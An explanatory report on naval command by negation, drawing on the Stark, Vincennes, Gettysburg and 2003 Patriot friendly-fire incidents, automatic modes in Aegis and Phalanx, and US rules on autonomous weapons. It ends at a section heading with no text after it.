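*The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (Hu and Lei, 2022) shows that a veto can be useful even when a subordinate wants the most forceful option whatever the facts are. In its example, an adviser always prefers an aggressive policy to a mild one, and either to no change. The policymaker gains 1 from the policy that suits the situation, loses 3 from the other, and gets nothing from no change. Without the adviser's knowledge, the policymaker does best to change nothing. But if the policymaker promises to accept every mild proposal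 and a random half of the aggressive ones, the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating, and the policymaker gains 0.75 on average. An admiral wouldn't decide on a torpedo attack at random, but could make forceful proposals harder to get approved.

Whether to fire is usually a yes-or-no question. *Accept or Reject* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) finds that for such questions, a superior with no information of their own gets the same outcome from taking advice as from delegating. If the admiral knows only what the air defence commander has reported, asking for approval just adds delay.

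How far this applies depends on how much admirals' and subordinates' aims differ. The difference is probably small in war, since everyone wants the carrier to survive. It is probably larger in peacetime, because the captain risks being hit, while much of the harm from shooting down an airliner falls on the government. If so, economic theory supports delegation in the wartime missile case and a firmer check in peacetime, as the simple model did.

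### Mission command and the other services

Armies also delegate, which they call mission command, but they can give a subordinate a more complete job than a navy can. McGrady (2001), in *Military organizations and the Navy Facilitating Joint Communication*, the CNA study cited earlier on the CWC's aims, describes the US Army as a set of nested units. A corps contains divisions, a division contains brigades, and so on down to the squad. Most levels have much the same tasks of attack, defence and support. A division commander can therefore assign a brigade an area and a purpose, and the brigade can pursue that purpose largely with its own troops and guns. McGrady thinks the Army needs this structure to manage tens of thousands of soldiers, but that it requires more planning and slows the Army down.

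A naval force has few units, and each is fast and can do several jobs, so the Navy divides command by function. The warfare commanders share destroyers instead of each having a complete small fleet, so one can spoil another's plan without knowing it. A veto is therefore more useful to the admiral than to a general whose brigades each have their own ground.

The US Air Force also divides command by function, but McGrady finds that it stresses planning, while the Navy stresses managing the battle as it happens. A central headquarters for the whole theatre issues an air tasking order, which allots aircraft to missions, and the crews decide how to carry them out. By 2001 the Navy was reshaping the CWC to resemble this headquarters, and McGrady warned that the Navy risked losing what it had learned from defending ships against fast attacks. One alternative was to keep the CWC and post permanent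 teams, with their own communications, in the other services' headquarters.

Central planning is vulnerable if an enemy can cut off the headquarters. Hostage and Broadwell (2014), in *Resilient Command and Control*, an article in a National Defense University journal, propose "distributed control" as the remedy. The theatre's air commander keeps command, but subordinates take over directing aircraft under rules the commander has set in advance. A radar aircraft that lost contact for a stated time would start directing the fighters in its region, using the existing tasking order. If the break lasted more than a day, subordinates would start on orders prepared for several days ahead. After days or weeks, isolated units could combine into larger ones.

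Hostage, who had commanded American air forces in the Middle East, would still withhold some decisions from subordinates. The article gives the example of a pilot leading a group of F-35 fighters. If war has become inevitable, she takes off already authorized to begin the attack. If the mission is a politically sensitive strike in an uncertain crisis, she must wait for a "go" call, whatever targets appear, and until then may use force only to defend herself and other friendly forces. The pilot, the aircraft and perhaps the target are the same in both cases, but a mistaken attack in the crisis could start a war, so L is enormous and consent is the better rule.

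In *Some Fundamental Concepts of C2 in Contested Environments*, an undated US Air Force paper, Lyle doubts that distributed control suits aircraft in general. Army units carry supplies and can work alone for a while, but a group of strike aircraft may depend on tankers, jamming and intelligence that other headquarters control, and the mission may fail if any one of these is missing. Authority to continue is then of little use, and Lyle thinks a pause may be wiser than pressing on. Warships fall between the two, because a destroyer can fight for days without a tanker but shares the defence of the carrier with the rest of the force.

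### When the link fails

Under mission command, superiors do most of their checking beforehand, by explaining the purpose and the limits. Subordinates can then keep acting on that intent when they are out of contact. In the model, the superior does without v and tries to lower q.

Command by negation adds a second check during the action, and this one needs a two-way link. If the link breaks, v falls to zero, as it does under radio silence, though the subordinate's orders haven't changed. The subordinate may not notice the break, having expected silence anyway. An acknowledgement from the admiral's staff would show that the report had arrived, but not that anyone had considered it. If actions need prior consent, a broken link blocks sound actions as well as mistaken ones.

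Sometimes the superior gives up the communications link on purpose. *5th generation fighter aircraft and future command and control* (Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker, 2020), a Norwegian defence research paper, describes "silent running", in which a stealthy aircraft avoids transmissions that might reveal it. Under the US Air Force rules it quotes, the commander transmits only if the pilot asks for information, in an emergency, or at times arranged in advance. The commander gains surprise but loses most of the chance to call the mission off. Suppose the arranged times are 20 and 40 minutes after take-off. If the pilot decides at minute 21 to attack at minute 30, the commander will probably hear about the attack ten minutes after it happens.

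## How has it performed in combat?

No navy has used the construct in the large fleet battle that Landersman had in mind. The combat record consists of smaller operations, and the best documented of them went wrong. In two of these, the attack on the *Stark* and the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655, the ships were not sailing with a carrier. Both incidents are evidence about leaving decisions to the officer on the scene, but they offer little evidence about the full set of warfare commanders.

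### Grenada and Beirut

Landing troops on a hostile shore has its own doctrine, which is older than the CWC. A fleet commander issues an "initiating directive" that names the commander of the landing and marks out an area of sea and coast. The landing commander controls every friendly ship in that area, including borrowed ones, so that nobody else can withdraw a destroyer while its guns are supporting the troops.

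Gillespie and colleagues report that nobody issued such a directive for either American operation of 1983. For the invasion of Grenada on 25 October, Vice Admiral Joseph Metcalf commanded a hastily assembled force that included the *Independence* carrier group and an amphibious group under Captain Carl Erie that had been on its way to Beirut. The carrier group's commander kept the right to use his ships as he saw fit, so he could have recalled those supporting the landing if he had felt threatened. No enemy attacked the carrier group, and the question never arose.

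A dispute over control of destroyers' gunfire arose at Beirut, where Marines had been ashore since September 1982. The fleet had few destroyers and needed them both to screen its larger ships and to fire in support of the Marines. Erie saw as many as three gunfire ships move in and out of position in a day. In December 1983 the antisurface warfare commander, in a cruiser 11 miles to the west, took over the authority to release the destroyers' guns, although he had neither the target lists nor the staff for the job. Erie resisted and let the destroyers fire when the Marines asked. The fleet commander eventually sided with Erie.

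*MAGTF Warlords*, a 1991 article by Pierce, a naval officer, in the Marine Corps' professional journal, gives a slightly different version, in which the amphibious commander actually had to get the antisurface commander's permission before firing back at enemy guns. In either version, the antisurface commander could act without asking but wanted the people supporting the Marines to ask him first. The admiral's veto didn't help, because the dispute was over who had authority over the ships, and the admiral couldn't settle that by staying silent.

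Neither account comes from an official inquiry, and both are part of a campaign to change the doctrine. Gillespie and colleagues still blame the failure to apply amphibious doctrine, not the CWC, and note that the dispute is much older. At Guadalcanal in 1942, the admiral in charge of the landing sent about 1,400 Marine reinforcements to an island 560 miles away without consulting the Marine general, and higher headquarters had to reverse the decision.

 

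The construct was probably partly to blame. If the 1983 manuals, like the modern ones, gave a warfare commander any authority the admiral had not withheld, then without a directive the antisurface commander could reasonably conclude that he controlled the destroyers' guns.

The proposed remedies differed over who should have overall command. In memoranda of 1988 and 1990, the US Third Fleet suggested making the landing commanders warfare commanders under the CWC. Gillespie and colleagues objected that this put the main task beneath the supporting one, since the fleet controls the sea in order to make the landing possible. They wanted one attack force commander, experienced in both kinds of work, above the CWC and the landing force. They also wanted to keep landings out of command by negation, because a landing needs close coordination and a commander with only a veto might not influence it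 at the critical moment.

Pierce preferred to include the Marines in the composite warfare structure. The Navy had tried this in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War, when it made a Marine colonel, William Rakow, the equal of the other warfare commanders. Pierce thought such improvised arrangements had worked but depended too much on the personalities involved. Under his plan, the Marine commander would normally be an equal, would serve under the amphibious commander during a landing, and would command that officer once control had passed ashore.

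The argument was still going on a generation later. In *Composite Warfare Doctrine*, Stepp (2015) again proposed an amphibious warfare commander inside the CWC and quoted the Joint Chiefs' 2014 admission that integrating the two doctrines "is difficult".

### The *Stark*

On the evening of 17 May 1987, the frigate *Stark* was patrolling the central Persian Gulf, outside the war zones that Iran and Iraq had declared. Shortly after nine o'clock, two Exocet missiles from an Iraqi fighter hit the ship, which fired no weapons before or after the attack. The missiles killed 37 sailors and wounded 21, according to *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark* (Crane, 2019).

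The *Stark*'s crew had more than an hour's warning. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* dates the first alert to 20:00, when an American radar aircraft reported the fighter through the destroyer *Coontz*. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the official investigation (U.S. Navy, 2018, released with many deletions), found that the *Coontz* kept reporting the fighter's position every three to five minutes. About 15 minutes before the attack, the *Stark*'s captain, Glenn Brindel, asked why his own radar had not found an aircraft that another ship was reporting. He went to his cabin at 20:58, and nobody told him when the radar did find it.

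In the captain's absence, the tactical action officer was responsible for fighting the ship. He assumed that the fighter would pass harmlessly, no closer than 11 nautical miles, although its missiles had a nominal range of 38. The watch prepared to collect data for the report they would have to write about the encounter. The fighter turned towards the ship when it was 30 miles away, and the first missile struck less than five minutes later.

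The crew and much of the equipment were not ready. The weapons control officer's post was empty, and the technician who ran a fire control radar and the close-in gun had left on personal business. The crew armed the decoy launchers only seconds before the first hit. The ship's second-in-command stood near the tactical action officer throughout those five minutes but did not notice anything wrong, because he had not asked what was happening.

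The Stark's crew had the authority to defend the ship. Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that Sharp concluded the combat system, properly used, could have defended the ship without it taking the first hit. Brindel and his weapons officer resigned and avoided courts-martial.

A veto was useless here because nobody proposed to do anything. Under command by negation, a superior hears what subordinates intend to do and can stop the bad actions. But a subordinate who intends nothing sends no message, and his superior cannot tell his silence from that of a ship with nothing to report. Someone following the *Coontz*'s reports could have asked the *Stark*'s crew what they meant to do about the fighter. Sharp's investigation concentrated on the ship and does not settle whether anyone above Brindel should have been doing so. Admiral Carlisle Trost, then head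 of the Navy, wrote that the Navy was examining the chain of command in the Gulf separately.

### The *Vincennes*

After the attack on the *Stark*, American captains in the Gulf received new rules of engagement. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described them in his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Captains did not have to wait until someone shot at them, and they had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships. A notice to airmen warned that aircraft that ignored radio calls might be at risk.

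The cruiser *Vincennes* arrived under these rules. On the morning of 3 July 1988 it went to help the frigate *Montgomery*, whose crew had seen Iranian gunboats closing on a merchant ship. The gunboats fired on the cruiser's helicopter, and two of them then turned towards the American ships. In this engagement the *Vincennes* and the *Montgomery* operated under command by consent. They asked for permission to engage, received it, and opened fire.

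The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* puts the take-off of Iran Air Flight 655 at 9:47, minutes after the shooting began. The airliner left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, and flew towards Dubai on a course straight towards the cruiser. It was in the air for seven minutes, and Captain Will Rogers had less than five of them to decide whether to fire. During that time he was also manoeuvring against the boats at up to 30 knots, with one gun out of action, and commanding two other ships.

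His crew made two errors about the aircraft. The first concerned its transponder, which answers radio interrogations with a code. Soon after the airliner took off, a sailor picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. The sailor had set his equipment to listen at the distance of the airfield and had to move the setting by hand as the aircraft flew on, so he may have picked up another aircraft's code. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else disputed the identification.

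The second error came when the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away. Rogers had been getting correct altitudes until an officer reported that the aircraft was descending. Three others believed the same, though the recorded data show it was climbing. Investigators never satisfactorily explained the mistake. Rogers gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. The missiles killed all 290 people aboard, according to a former State Department official in ADST's oral history *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014).

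While the aircraft was still more than 20 miles away, the crew of the *Vincennes* reported an Iranian F-14 to Rogers's superior headquarters, Joint Task Force Middle East, and said they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. They asked the headquarters to concur. It did, and told them to warn the aircraft first, which they were already doing. Rogers then held his fire past the 20-mile mark. Based on the aircraft's closing speed of five to six miles a minute, he gave the order to fire 70 to 80 seconds after that mark, so the headquarters had at least that long to veto the attack.

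The headquarters had time to say no but had no reason to, because it knew only what the *Vincennes* had reported, which was a fighter. This matches the theoretical result about yes-or-no decisions, in which consulting a superior who has no independent information adds nothing. The silent-aircraft example in the earlier calculations assumed that prior approval would catch 80 percent of mistakes. Here the headquarters gave something very close to prior approval and did not catch the mistake.

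The false picture lasted well beyond those 80 seconds. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first public account with the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators. Crowe said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside the air corridor, but the investigators found that it was climbing at 400 to 475 miles an hour inside the corridor. A headquarters in the Gulf could hardly have corrected these errors in a minute if the most senior officer in the armed forces was still repeating them after the event.

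In his endorsement, Crowe defends Rogers on the ground that the errors made little difference. He argues that even without the F-14 report, the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way, because an attacker might climb or descend, use a civil code or none, and hide in an air corridor. Crowe may be right about what Rogers could have done in the time he had. But if none of the evidence that distinguished an airliner from a fighter could have changed the decision, then the rules and the ship's position had largely determined it already. Rogers's superior had a better opportunity to intervene earlier, when the two ships asked permission to engage the boats near a working airport and he could have refused.

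### The Red Sea and the *Gettysburg*

From November 2023, the Houthi movement in Yemen attacked shipping in the Red Sea, mostly with missiles and drones. By the end of 2024 it had tried to hit US Navy forces more than 200 times, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). A Navy officer quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* said that over 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting.

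Some of these decisions left no time for anyone outside the ship to intervene. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US naval forces in the region, said in a television interview in February 2024 that a captain might have nine to fifteen seconds to decide whether to shoot at a ballistic missile. In practice, that captain has full delegation. Slower drones allowed minutes, so an admiral's staff could in principle follow the engagement and object.

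The clearest test of such an objection came on the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, when the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two American fighters. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) records that she had deployed as air and missile defence commander for the *Harry S. Truman* carrier strike group. Her captain, Justin Hodges, therefore held the veto over every other ship's air defence. When his own ship fired, only the admiral and the admiral's staff stood above him.

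He had little recent practice working with them. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the *Gettysburg* had spent seven of the previous 45 days with the group. A shortage of tankers had cut a planned ten-day exercise with the group to two days. American strike groups normally train together before they deploy, in a large exercise where, according to the defence columnist Laird, the separate parts learn to fight as a team. But a cruiser that then sails elsewhere loses some of that teamwork. Stationing the air defence commander away from the carrier protects the group against losing all its leaders at once, but the separation can also do harm, as the Navy saw with the *Gettysburg*.

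The carrier's aircraft struck Yemen that evening. The *Gettysburg*'s officers had taken no part in planning the strike, and Hodges had not fully approved the accompanying air defence plan. His watch team did not understand when the aircraft would return. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, and the carrier's staff reassigned strike aircraft to defend the group, which surprised Hodges enough that he called his superiors.

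By then, Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours. The identification equipment on the cruiser *Gettysburg*, which should have marked friendly aircraft, was faulty. The radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble, and the *Gettysburg* had reduced its own radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. The watch was also changing, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the incoming operators did not know about the identification fault. They believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. Two fighters returning to the carrier appeared as unknown contacts, and the team mistook them for antiship cruise missiles.

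The *Gettysburg* fired one missile at 23:25 Greenwich time and another about a minute later. The first destroyed an F/A-18 whose two crew members ejected just in time. The second passed about 100 feet from its target. The cruiser was tracking a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

The strike group's staff learned of the first engagement at 23:25, leaving practically no time to veto that missile. They had about a minute to veto the second. Unlike the headquarters in the *Vincennes* case, the staff also had its own information. At 23:25 the group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile, and a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us." Yet the battle watch captain, the officer on duty for the group, gave no order to cancel the engagement or cease fire for almost five minutes. Investigators found that the admiral should have stopped the second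 shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Some calls to cease fire went out on the radio, but people in the cruiser ignored them or did not hear them.

Investigators put most of the blame on Hodges, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent", but also concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little training together, a lack of cohesion across the group, and, in the cruiser, a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, added that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

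The equipment was also partly to blame. The Navy found the identification problem in other classes of ship and has spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that the *Gettysburg* shares with most American escorts. But better equipment alone does not prevent this sort of error. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* notes that the *Gettysburg* had far more advanced sensors and networks than the *Vincennes* did in 1988.

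The command structure gave the admiral's staff a veto and, for the second missile, barely enough time to use it. But command by negation depends on prior agreement, and that was missing. The air defence commander did not know the plan, and the staff had hardly practised stopping him. It is hard to conclude more, because this was the most heavily redacted of the four reports the Navy released together, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. The reason for Hodges's departure in January 2025 is also unclear. Air Force Times treats it as a consequence of the shootdown, while The Washington Times notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour.

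### Failing to shoot and shooting wrongly

The crews of the *Stark* and the *Vincennes* each had a little under five minutes to act after the first clear sign of danger. The *Stark*'s crew assumed that an attacker was harmless, and the *Vincennes*'s crew assumed that an airliner was attacking. Rules of engagement that make the first error less likely tend to make the second more likely, and the Navy changed its rules between the two incidents. The new rules can't have caused the false reports aboard the *Vincennes*, but they did encourage a captain with doubtful information to fire.

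Command by negation gives a superior a chance, however small, to stop a wrong shot, but no comparable way to notice that a subordinate has failed to take a necessary one. The combat record is too small to show whether this makes inaction its typical failure. The record is also skewed, because whether anyone investigates a decision depends on how it turned out.

| | The contact was hostile | The contact was friendly or harmless |
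|---|---|---|
| The ship fired | A success, usually with a short announcement | *Vincennes*, *Gettysburg*: formal investigations |
| The ship held fire | *Stark*: formal investigation, because the missiles hit | A routine event that leaves little trace |

The *Gettysburg* shootdown led to three separate reviews, Breaking Defense (2025) reported the following month. Successful interceptions do not seem to have led to any comparable public reviews. The military's first announcement mentioned only the aircraft that the cruiser had shot down, not the near miss of the second fighter, so the public might not have heard about either missile if both had missed.

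The rate of mistakes about friendly aircraft should be measured against the number of friendly aircraft that the ships tracked and left alone. The Navy has not published that number, but it must be far larger than the number of Houthi attacks. Dividing one friendly-fire incident by 200 Houthi attacks, which gives half a percent, is therefore the wrong calculation. There is also no comparison with ships that came under similar attack but had to ask permission before firing.

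The veto is even harder to assess. If an admiral's staff cancels a mistaken engagement in time, the aircraft is unharmed and nobody investigates. The investigations therefore cover only cases in which the veto failed or came too late, and cannot be used to estimate how often it works.

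## Which weapons already fire under a human veto, and what rules govern them?

Since the 1980s, the US armed forces have had weapons that can choose a target and fire at it unless someone stops them. The Washington think tank CNAS's paper *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) names the Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's Aegis combat system as the main examples. Both have an automatic mode for raids too large for human operators to handle, and both can return quickly to human control. Command by negation therefore already applies to machines in close defence against missiles.

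### Aegis and Phalanx

Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and missile launchers. The crew programs it in advance with rules that the Navy calls doctrine statements. A rule might cover any contact that is within a certain range, flies low and fast towards the ship, and does not answer the radio signals that friendly aircraft answer. The crew also chooses how much the computer may do when a contact fits a rule. Operators can carry out every step themselves, or the computer can prepare the shot and wait for an operator to release it. In the most automatic setting, the system fires at any contact that fits the rule unless an operator stops it with a switch that blocks firing.

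Phalanx is a rapid-firing 20-millimetre gun with its own radar, and is a ship's last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, the gun searches for contacts, uses their speed and course to determine whether they are threats, and opens fire. In manual mode, it does the same but fires only when an operator orders it to. The gun does not check for friendly identification signals, so the crew must consider nearby aircraft before switching it to automatic.

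CNN reported that in January 2024 the destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx against a Houthi missile about a mile away. At 300 metres a second, a missile covers a nautical mile in about six seconds. An operator would have that long to notice that the gun was aiming at the wrong thing and stop it.

The gun can also hit a friendly ship while working as set. In February 1991, an Iraqi missile was flying towards the battleship *Missouri*, which released clouds of metal strips to confuse the missile's radar. The frigate *Jarrett*'s Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired at the strips, and four rounds struck the *Missouri*.

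When people command other people by negation, one weakness is that a superior can't easily notice when a subordinate fails to act. An automatic mode corrects this. The *Stark* carried a Phalanx in 1987, but the crew had left it on standby. In automatic mode, the gun might have fired even though nobody in the operations room had recognised the danger.

An Aegis rule resembles a warfare commander's standing authority, since in both cases someone senior sets limits beforehand and the shot goes ahead unless someone objects. But a warfare commander can hold fire when a contact meets every written condition and still looks wrong, whereas the computer fires at any contact that meets the conditions. The rule is closer to a pre-planned response, except that the computer also determines whether the stated condition has occurred. Most of the human judgement therefore comes earlier, when the captain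 approves the rule and allows the crew to switch on the automatic mode.

### The Patriot deaths of 2003

Patriot is a land-based system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it killed three allied airmen in two incidents.

The first was on 23 March, local time, when a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the computer's criteria for this class were too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world when the crew needed to recognise only those Iraq had. The Tornado's identification equipment was not working, probably because of a power failure. The battery was still waiting for its communications equipment, so its crew could not see the wider air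 picture.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. Both men in the Tornado died. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The board treated the launch as the crew's decision, so this was closer to command by consent than to command by negation. The crew approved the launch without catching the mistake because they knew little beyond the computer's output, much as the *Vincennes*'s headquarters knew only what the ship had reported.

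On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 from the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The battery's computer was in automatic mode, but its launchers were on standby and could not fire. The system then displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, possibly because of interference between radars. An officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. Once the launchers were ready, the system fired two missiles without a further order, and they hit White's aircraft.

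On this account, nobody had decided to shoot. Only the standby setting had been preventing a launch, and the order to prepare removed it, leaving no time for a veto. A human subordinate told to get ready still has to form an intention to fire, even if they don't announce it. The crew needed to understand that, in this mode, an order to get ready was also permission to fire.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and reported in January 2005. It judged that the system had done well against ballistic missiles, having engaged nine of them. It blamed the friendly fire on three weaknesses:

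- The system for identifying friendly aircraft by coded radio signals, known as Mode 4, performed poorly.
- Air defence units did not share and combine what their sensors detected.
- Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

An automatic procedure would have suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error could be expected to happen. For example, if each of some 60 units had seen each sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three mistaken engagements. So a crew can't show that an automatic mode is safe by running it for a few weeks without incident.

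The board recommended better identification, a shared air picture, and more operator involvement, supported by new software, displays and training. The United States and its NATO allies have since replaced Mode 4 with the newer Mode 5, and the US Army has developed a network that gives Patriot launchers data from other radars. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the incidents, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army had been slower to change how it trained crews than to change the equipment. Similar faults in identification and data sharing contributed to the *Gettysburg*'s mistake in 2024.

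### What the Pentagon's rules require

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It classifies weapons by what the operator does, and its categories roughly match the ways an admiral and a subordinate can divide a decision.

| Category in the directive | What the operator does | Closest form of command |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Selects the target, or a specific group such as one flight of aircraft | Direct order or command by consent |
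| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Activates the weapon, and can stop an engagement | Command by negation |
| Other autonomous weapon | Activates the weapon, which then selects and engages targets | Full delegation |

A weapon counts as operator-supervised if its design lets operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The definition does not require that someone watch constantly or that the operator be able to stop the first shot. A weapon whose operator could stop only the second missile might therefore qualify, depending on how much damage the Pentagon considers unacceptable.

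The directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but it does not define "appropriate". CNAS points out that, contrary to what many readers assume, the directive does not require a person to approve or supervise each engagement. Senior reviewers can approve a fully autonomous weapon if its design, testing and intended use allow enough human judgment elsewhere.

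Some of the requirements bear directly on a veto. The controls must show operators what they need to do and what the system will do by itself, which is what the Patriot crew needed to know about "ready". A weapon must also finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for more input. A weapon that asks for input returns to command by consent when it reaches its limits, as a warfare commander must.

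New autonomous weapons normally need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before they enter service. Two under secretaries of defence and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide each time. They check, among other things, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, the testing against an enemy who adapts, and the plan for monitoring the weapon in service.

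Weapons like Aegis and Phalanx are exempt from this review. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, or bases with people in them, against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise, as long as the targets are equipment and not people. It also covers the defence of uncrewed vessels, where the supervisor may have to be somewhere else and rely on a radio link. Because having a veto helps a weapon avoid the strictest review, it matters whether anyone can really use the veto. Exempt weapons must still go through testing and legal review.

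The exemption depends on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon. The two Patriot crews thought they were firing at missiles, which are equipment, but they hit aircraft and killed the people aboard.

Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the senior reviews are because the Pentagon does not say which weapons have gone through one, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need, though a law in U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the Secretary of Defense to give notice of waivers.

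### The pending revision

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and, according to a primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026), had last updated it in January 2023. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it again within 90 days and required annual reviews after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to ask the Secretary of Defense how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He warned that an enemy might trick a hastily introduced weapon into killing allied troops or civilians to make the host country withdraw permission for American bases.

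The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force as of early December 2026.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April. The new version describes an expected move from current systems, in which a human starts each action, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would extend command by negation from close defence to choosing targets in general. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

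In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the introduction of anti-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and that commanders should weigh both the risk of delay and the risk of using the weapon. Weighing both is sensible, and both risks are part of the simple model of consent and negation. But many of these weapons could qualify for the directive's exemption for local defence, and the legal review would then be one of the few remaining checks before use.

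Supervision also has to continue after a weapon enters service. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons and other tools. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage.

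The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put stronger requirements into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an engagement, and records of how a weapon selected its targets. The closely related bill text published by the U.S. Senate (2026) would have personnel "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons that use AI, which is a stronger requirement than designing them so that they can be monitored. The committee's draft would also create a database of failures and near misses, which could show how often a veto works. Investigations of disasters can't show this. Liang called the bill's path through Congress uncertain, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

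### What the law of armed conflict asks of a veto

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would break international law. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the armed forces buy or modify autonomous weapons. These reviews consider how the armed forces intend to use a weapon, but they can't settle whether each later attack will be lawful.

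The people responsible for each attack must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, according to the summary of the rules in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The protocol requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, a precaution especially relevant to a veto. The *San Remo Manual* (1994), an expert restatement of the law of naval warfare, similarly requires attackers to stop if the harm to civilians would be excessive.

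A veto lets the crew carry out this duty only if someone has the information and time to use it. Cancelling may not be feasible with six seconds left. In that case, the captain has to take precautions earlier, when deciding whether to switch on the automatic mode, and may have to leave it off near a busy air route. These rules protect civilians but not friendly combat aircraft, so a crew can kill people on its own side without breaking them.

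Responsibility is harder to assign. Under the international doctrine of command responsibility, a commander who knew, or should have known, about war crimes by subordinates is criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish them. In *The Culture of Command*, Pyle (2019) quotes the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who objects that this doctrine governs relations between humans and that a machine is not a subordinate in the relevant sense. The objection seems right, but it matters less for ship defence than it might elsewhere, because a captain who orders the crew to switch on an automatic mode is using a weapon and is directly responsible for that decision.

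Pyle, a Navy lawyer, relies on the US Navy's broader tradition, in which captains answer for nearly everything that happens aboard. In 2017, the destroyer *Fitzgerald* collided with a merchant ship near Japan, and seven sailors died. The officer on watch had not called the captain as required, but the Navy still charged the captain. It later dropped the charges for reasons unrelated to their merits. Pyle asks why a captain should answer for an unpredictable officer but not for a machine that follows its programming.

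One reply is that captains train and supervise their officers but may have almost no influence over how a machine works. This reply is weak for Aegis, because the crew chooses its rules and the captain can read them. It would be stronger for a system that learned to recognise targets from data, because the captain could not read its criteria in the same way.

### The talks in Geneva

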